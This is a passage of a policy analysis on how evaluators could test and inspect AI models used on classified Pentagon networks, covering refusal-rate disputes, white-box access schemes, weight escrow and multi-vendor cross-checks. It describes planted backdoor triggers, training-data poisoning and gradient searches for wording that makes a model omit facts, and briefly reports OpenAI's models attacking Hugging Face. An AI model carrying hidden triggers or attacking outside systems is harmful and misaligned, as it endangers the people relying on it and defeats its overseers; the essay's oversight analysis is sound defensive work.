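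Amodei was attacking a rival that had just taken over his company's business. His memo drew a backlash even from people who had been broadly sympathetic to Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and he later apologized for it. But the OpenAI employee makes much the same technical point, using the example of an AI tax auditor that couldn't tell its superiors had picked a target for political reasons. The limit is probably real, since this employee accepts it despite supporting the deal, but nobody has published evidence for Amodei's percentages.

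OpenAI writes of "verifying" that the department respects the limits but does not specify whether the classifiers can also block prompts. If they can, OpenAI has kept a technical power that Anthropic did not have over Claude Gov. Under Secretary Michael's original case against Anthropic was that a vendor might interrupt a military operation, and that concern applies more to a vendor-controlled filter that blocks prompts than to Claude Gov's passive monitor. CNBC reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that Defense Secretary Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the contract.

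Outsiders can't check any of this. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for never explaining what the stack is, or how its experts could oversee a department with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told the outlet that only releasing the contract would clarify matters. The contract would show what OpenAI may do, but not how well the classifiers work. To measure that, an independent tester would have to try forbidden prompts on the installed system and count how many got through.

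OpenAI's description also applies only to deployments under its Pentagon agreement. Microsoft's classified Azure service and the o3 model at Los Alamos came earlier, under other arrangements, and may have different filters.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The disputed document the government released to The Intercept is version P00003 of OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. It defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates".

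OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an early draft by the department, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the department had removed it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI.

Some evidence, however, suggests that the copy was final. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate document shows that both parties signed an expanded P00003 on February 6, but not which text it contained. The Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the copy was final, then withdrew the confirmation after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the copy was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

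A mix-up is plausible because negotiators exchange many drafts and a records office can easily release the wrong one. The signed P00003 would settle the question, but The Intercept did not have it when it published. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI and the Pentagon denied agreeing to the phrase "minimal refusal rates", but in the statements The Intercept quotes, neither denied that Mission Models exist. The February 27 amendment still has the heading about testing them. OpenAI may therefore have a government variant of its own, with a refusal rate that outsiders don't know.

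Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards", but it could have meant something narrower. According to The Intercept, the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes. A military planner might need a model without that refusal, and the same model could still refuse to help make a nerve agent. OpenAI could supply such a model without breaking its promise not to supply "guardrails off" models. A refusal rate also depends on the prompts used to measure it. A model that refuses 1% of requests for routine staff work might refuse most questions about air strikes, so "minimal" is hard to interpret without a list of the test prompts.

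### Google and xAI

There is much less public evidence about Google and xAI. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reports that both companies accepted the "all lawful use" clause and "even removed some model-level restrictions". Albergotti doesn't specify which restrictions, or whether the companies retrained the models or only changed their settings. OpenAI, by contrast, put the public version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, with its standard guardrails. Its published results should therefore apply fairly well there, unless the platform adds its own instructions or tools.

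Evidence from GenAI.mil doesn't establish what Google and xAI supplied for secret networks, because the platform is unclassified. Google's spokesperson described access to its "commercial models", but the company's agreement reportedly also covers adjusting filters at the government's request. The Pentagon's AI chief testified about a "Grok Gov Model", and the name suggests a separate variant. Readers would need to know what the companies changed before applying published test results for Gemini or Grok to the classified versions.

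### Tests of the variants, and how old they are

The Pentagon and the cloud companies have tested Claude Gov itself but have not published the results. The best-known outside evaluations of Claude were of related models. The Energy Department's top-secret tests began with Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, almost a year before the Pentagon started using Claude Gov. The Commerce Department's testers often receive models with weakened safeguards, which may resemble a government variant more closely than the public version does. But those models haven't necessarily had the extra training in languages and intelligence work that Claude Gov received.

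Models on classified systems have often been older than public ones, as a few cases with known dates show. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft announced it on the top-secret cloud 14 months later, and accreditation took another eight months. GPT-4o took about eight months in all. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it was running at Los Alamos by late August. Oracle announced Grok 4 for its classified regions about six months after the public release, though it may not have been usable yet. These cases suggest a typical lag of several months, compared with Hegseth's target of 30 days. They don't prove a trend, because the dates come from different hosts and mark different events.

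Government agencies can also get a model before the public does. News reports said the National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's Mythos around April 2026, when the company was still limiting it to selected partners.

Age is the easiest difference to deal with if the evaluator knows the exact version. An older commercial model usually has its own system card, which the evaluator can read instead of the latest one. That card won't cover attacks discovered later, which the developer may have defended against only in newer models. For a government variant, the evaluator also needs to know which commercial model it came from and what the developer changed afterward.

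### The developer has the model and the government has the prompts

Anthropic knows how it trained Claude Gov but can't see what the military does with it. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that U.S. Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the company's tools played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Anthropic therefore can't compare its test results with how the model performs in use unless a customer tells it what happened.

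Researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, question whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to vet proprietary AI systems and monitor their performance. The government can read every prompt and reply, but it may not be able to examine the model that produces the replies.

Suppose an analyst notices that Claude Gov has changed "possible" to "confirmed" in a summary of a secret report. The cause could be the government fine-tuning, the integrator's instructions, a second document that a search tool added, or a fault that Anthropic has already corrected in a newer version. Anthropic has the weights and researchers needed to tell these causes apart, but it doesn't have the report. The department could show the report to cleared Anthropic staff or send Anthropic an unclassified imitation. If Anthropic's copy summarizes the imitation correctly, neither side will know whether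 the imitation lacked the detail that triggered the error or the installed system differs from the one Anthropic tested.

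## How could evaluators get deeper access, and what would it cost?

To explain a failure like this one, an evaluator would need both the government's secret report and the developer's model. The Pentagon could bring the two together by using a model whose weights are already public, sending analysis code to the machines that hold a closed model, sending cleared testers to the developer, or having a third party keep a copy of the weights. A cheaper option would be to leave access as it is and negotiate better terms for updates.

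### Open-weight models on classified networks

To inspect an open-weight model, an agency would download the weight file on an unclassified machine, compare its hash with the developer's, scan it for malicious code, carry it across the air gap and load it onto machines the agency administers. Its testers would then have full white-box access and could record activations, calculate gradients, fine-tune the model or run Microsoft's backdoor scanner without asking a company's permission. They usually wouldn't get the training data, although Nvidia has published much of the data behind its Nemotron models. Lamerton and Roger found that training data can reveal hidden behaviors that prompts miss.

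Nvidia and Reflection, a startup that set out to build open-weight models, signed agreements with the Pentagon in May 2026. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* does not name the models either company would supply, and it does not promise testers the weight files. The agreements therefore don't establish that anyone has inspected an open-weight model on a classified network.

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The larger one fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a test office could study it cheaply. But its weights would reveal little about the ChatGPT that Maven users query, which is a separate model.

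How much ability an agency gives up by choosing an open-weight model is uncertain. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. But DeepSeek was assessing its own product, and the Pentagon is unlikely to run a Chinese model on a secret network. The gap could be larger for Nvidia's and Reflection's models. OpenAI's 2025 models are probably further behind simply because they are older.

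Closed models tend to reach classified networks several months late. An open-weight model that trails closed models by five months but takes only a few weeks to install might be as good as the closed model already in the enclave. An agency could check this by testing both models on the same 500 field reports.

Publishing the weights also helps the enemy. A foreign intelligence service can use gradients to search for wording that makes the model leave facts out of a summary, then plant that wording in documents it expects Americans to capture. An air gap wouldn't keep those documents out. The Pentagon's testers can run the same search first, but they have to find every serious weakness, while the attacker needs only one. An open-weight model is therefore easier to inspect but not necessarily safer to use.

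### Analysis code that runs beside the weights

A host could give testers de facto white-box access to a closed model by running their analysis code for them. In an enclave, it could work as follows:

1. The testers write their analysis code and try it on an open-weight model.
2. The host and cleared staff from the developer check what the code does and what it will return.
3. The host runs the code on the servers that hold the weights, with the test office's secret reports as input.
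4. A filter limits the size and type of the output.
5. The testers receive the results, and the host keeps a log.

Suppose the test office wants to know why a model changes "possible" to "confirmed". Its code runs 500 reports through the model, records the activations just before the model writes that word, and trains a probe to predict from them whether the original report was uncertain. If the probe predicts well at every layer, the model still had the information about uncertainty when it wrote the wrong word. If the probe fails, the model may have lost the information while reading. These two faults would need different corrections.

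The testers need only one accuracy figure per layer from this experiment. In a model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer, the raw activations would take up about two megabytes per token, so 500 reports of 1,000 tokens would fill a terabyte.

Raw activations can also give away weights. A language model's last step is usually a multiplication:

z = Wh

A model computes its token scores by multiplying the last layer's activations by a table of weights. If that layer has 10,000 activations per token, a tester who receives both the activations and the scores for 10,000 tokens can solve for the table exactly, provided the tokens' activations are independent. Ten reports could supply that many tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would contain 500 million weights, or 0.05% of a trillion-weight model. That loss would be small, but a tester with activations from every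 layer could also train imitations of the model's other parts. A filter that returns only summary figures would prevent this.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service for academic researchers, already runs visitors' analysis code on shared copies of open-weight models. No cloud company has announced an equivalent for a closed model on a classified network. OpenAI has a related arrangement with Goodfire, a company that studies model internals. Goodfire's researchers will analyze those internals with Goodfire's own platform, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But they will work inside OpenAI, and mainly for its own researchers.

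Reviewing every piece of code could make this arrangement too slow to be useful. Researchers looking for a hidden fault usually choose each experiment after seeing the last result. If an investigation takes 20 rounds and each review takes three days, the reviews alone take 60 days, twice the Pentagon's target for fielding a new model. The host could avoid most of the delay by approving standard operations in advance, such as training a probe or searching with gradients, and reviewing only unusual requests.

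The testers would also depend on the host to run their code correctly. They could check this by running the same code on an open-weight model twice, once through the interface and once on their own machine. Matching results would rule out most software faults, though a dishonest host could still run the code correctly during the check and not at other times.

### Cleared testers at the developer

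An agency could instead send cleared people who know machine learning to work in the developer's offices. The developer would screen them for conflicts of interest, give them laptops and accounts, and agree on what they may access. They would examine the model, question its engineers and write a report for the department. The team could have full white-box access, along with training data, source code and intermediate versions of the model, which ordinary customers never receive.

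No government team is publicly known to do this at a Pentagon supplier, but civilian evaluators began to in late 2026. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, the company announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. The terms differ a good deal:

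| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff have them | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected internal tests and old transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of the public report | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
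| What the evaluators can disclose about the limits | Whether they think a redaction was justified | How redactions and refusals to confirm staff statements affected their conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the company can redact certain categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Redacting architecture could make white-box work harder to report publicly, because readers can't judge an analysis of a model's layers without knowing how they fit together.

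METR worked under broader redaction terms for a review it published in November. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on what was missing. METR still disagreed with Anthropic publicly under these terms. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

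A defense contract could give the Pentagon's test office the right to an unredacted report, so redactions would matter less to the department than to the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement, in which a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get an unredacted version. Outsiders would probably learn less than they do from the civilian reports, since both the company and the government could withhold parts.

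Visiting testers can look for faults that the finished weights may hide. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures and monitoring as well as on the model. The training data might be the most useful material for the Pentagon, because if someone has planted a hidden trigger, the examples that taught the model to respond to it may still be in the developer's records. A developer intent on sabotage could hide those records, so the method is better at finding poisoning by an outsider or unauthorized work by an employee.

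*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) questions whether evaluators whom a company invites in can hold it to account. It argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. But Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

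Early experience at OpenAI supports the objection about authority. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Apollo Research considers its access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

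The Pentagon would be in a stronger position than a nonprofit because it is a customer. It could make access a condition of payment and stop using a model if the developer expelled the testers. This would work only while the department had another supplier ready.

Even with generous access, the team would be studying the developer's copy of the model. A hash could confirm that the enclave's copy has the same weights, but the secret prompts would still be in the enclave. The developer would need a room accredited for classified data, or the team would have to move between the developer's offices and the enclave, taking only unclassified notes out of the enclave.

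The testers may also lack good methods. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A team studying why a model overstates certainty has less of this problem, since anyone can count those errors. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

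### Weights in escrow

Business customers sometimes protect themselves against a software company's collapse by having a third party, called an escrow agent, hold its source code. The agent gives the customer the code if an agreed event occurs. The Pentagon could ask for the same arrangement with model weights.

The developer would deposit an encrypted copy of each approved model with an escrow agent, including the code and documentation needed to run it. The agent would confirm that the copy's hash matched that of the model in the enclave. The contract would list the events that release the copy, such as the developer's bankruptcy, its refusal to support the model during a military operation, or an unexplained failure that an arbitrator considers serious. The contract would also limit what the government could do with the released copy, for example by allowing it to inspect the model but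 not to train a successor.

The parties could divide the decryption key so that no single one of them could open the file. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key *k* is the starting point of a straight line:

f(x) = k + ax

The developer gets f(1), the agency f(2) and the agent f(3). If *k* is 7 and the random number *a* is 5, their shares are 12, 17 and 22. Any two of them can work out the line and therefore the key. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, so one share alone reveals nothing about the key. The agency and the agent could open the file over the developer's objection, but the agency could not do so alone.

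Escrow would give evaluators full white-box access once the weights were released, but no additional access before then. No frontier developer is publicly known to have deposited weights for a defense customer on these terms. Los Alamos has OpenAI's weights on its own machine, but as a working copy rather than an escrow deposit.

Escrow might release the weights too late to help. A test office needs to examine a model before approving it, and a dispute over whether a release event has occurred could outlast the model's useful life. The parties could solve this by making a scheduled evaluation one of the release events. But the government would then receive the weights for every major version, and a developer willing to accept that might prefer to let the host run the analysis. Escrow is more useful as insurance, because it would let the department keep a model running and investigate a failure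 after the developer had gone, as long as the department had the machines and people to do so.

### Terms for replacing a model

The Pentagon already tests each new Claude before putting it into service and decides when to switch. A contract could turn this practice into a right and extend it to hosts that update a model for all their customers at once. A clause might read:

> The developer shall supply a SHA-256 hash of every weight file and adapter at delivery. The host shall recalculate these hashes whenever it loads the model and report any mismatch within one day. The developer shall give 30 days' notice before replacing the model and list the changes to its training, refusals and known faults. The host shall keep the approved version in service until the government accepts the replacement in writing.

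The developer and the host would each have to sign the part that applies to them. The host would also need to report changes to the temperature, the filters and the system instructions, because none of these affects the hash.

These terms give evaluators better documents and a stable model to test, but no access to its internals. The department could add token probabilities, fine-tuning or the right to write the first words of a reply, all of which a host can offer through an endpoint. No public contract contains all of these provisions, although the redacted parts of OpenAI's agreement could include some of them.

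Commanders may object that testing delays a better model for the people who need it. If a developer releases a model every 60 days and testing takes 14, users spend almost a quarter of their time on the older version. For summaries of field reports, 14 days should be enough. A script can produce 5,000 summaries overnight, and if each one takes three minutes to grade, ten people can grade them all in 25 hours of work each. The department could also let a commander waive the test in an emergency, if someone records the waiver and finishes the test afterward.

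### What deeper access would cost

| Arrangement | New copies of secret weights | Who gains the ability to read them | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | None | Nobody, since anyone can read them already | Machines and staff to run the model |
| Analysis code run by the host | None | Nobody, if the filter works | Software, code review and processor time |
| Testers at the developer | None | The visiting team, if the terms allow it | Specialists with clearances |
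| Escrow | At least one | The agency, after a release | Secure storage and a machine that can run the model |
| Terms for updates | None | Nobody | A second set of processors during each test |

Developers have good reason to worry about theft. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on a five-level scale for protecting model weights, developed by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) explains that such defenses may stop criminals but not highly skilled government hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Reuters could not verify the report and that Anthropic said RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal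 systems. The exact level is therefore in dispute, but the weakness is real, since Anthropic's own August risk report described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel exploits as "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

That weakness makes theft a poorer argument against inspection inside an enclave. Suppose a developer's own network has a 5% chance of losing the weights in a given year and an air-gapped copy has a 0.5% chance. (These figures are invented.) If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy is

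1 − 0.95 × 0.995 = 5.5%

Most of the risk of weight theft is at the developer. The enclave already has a copy of the weights, so running approved analysis code there adds less risk than installing the model did. A government variant needs more caution because, if the developer fine-tuned it on secret documents, a thief might recover parts of them from the weights.

The risk is greater when outsiders work at the developer. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times that to improve security, they would have to restrict employees' access to sensitive information. Embedding evaluators with employee-like access would instead increase the number of people with access. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried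 and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Rosen also wants the government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and security expertise. The Pentagon could offer that help in exchange for inspection.

Trade secrets are a separate problem because a tester can learn them without copying a file. Someone who sees which training data Anthropic uses, or how Claude's layers fit together, will still know it after changing jobs. The Pentagon relies partly on cloud companies to test Claude, some of which develop competing models. A developer would probably be more willing to open its model to federal employees or a nonprofit laboratory than to a competitor.

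White-box work also needs scarce processors inside the enclave. A two-terabyte model would need at least 11 processors with 192 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory needed for the calculation. Computing gradients takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model forward. A test office could do white-box work at night on servers that analysts use by day. Running two versions side by side during a test period needs a second set of processors for the whole period.

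Qualified evaluators may be harder to find than processors. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months, for an assessment that Apollo considers too narrow. If the Pentagon did as much work on each of four developers twice a year, it would need 16 full-time specialists with clearances, equal to about a third of the operational test office's staff.

A developer might refuse to sell on these terms. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business over two restrictions on use, so a company could plausibly do the same to protect its weights. But Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has agreed to give outside assessors checkpoints, source code and training data where an assessment needs them. This suggests that companies object more to losing control of the files than to inspection, so they would probably accept analysis by the host more readily than escrow. If every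 developer refused, the department would have to choose between closed models it can't inspect and open-weight models that may be less capable.

### Several vendors and realistic tests

The money needed for deeper access might protect soldiers better if the War Department spent it on more suppliers and more realistic tests. The department has already adopted part of this approach by promising an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". With several suppliers, the military can switch models if a developer withdraws or a model does badly. A good test on real tasks measures the errors that users will encounter, so evaluators don't have to guess what a pattern of activations means for an analyst.

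Using several vendors can also help catch hidden faults if two models process the same report and a person checks where their outputs differ. A model that overstates certainty in 12 of 500 summaries has an error rate of 2.4%. If a second model has the same rate and its errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one report in 1,700. In practice their errors will overlap more often, because developers train on much of the same text. If four of each model's 12 errors are shared, both will be wrong on one report in 125.

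The comparison works better against sabotage by a developer. OpenAI and xAI have no obvious reason to plant the same trigger, so a phrase that makes one model leave out facts should not affect the other. A person comparing the summaries would have a fair chance of noticing the omission, even without knowing the trigger. An outsider who poisons websites that both developers use for training could still corrupt both models.

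Buying from several companies provides none of this protection if each analyst uses only one model. Running two models on every report roughly doubles the computing cost, and someone has to settle any disagreements between them. This may be worth doing for target identification, where a mistake can kill people, but not for routine staff work.

There is a strong case for using several vendors to measure accuracy and keep a supply of models. The case is weaker when the department needs to know why a model failed, or whether a correction removed the fault or only taught the model to pass the test. To answer those questions, the department would need analysis by the host or testers at the developer.

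Toh and Mullins argue that because the military mostly rents AI, it has limited ability to oversee the models that guide its operations. They think the government must accept the inefficiency and upfront cost of building its own expertise, though they don't want the military to stop buying commercial technology. The Pentagon would need much of that expertise even if it never examined a model's weights, because someone has to write the test reports, grade the summaries and recognize when two vendors' models are making the same mistake.
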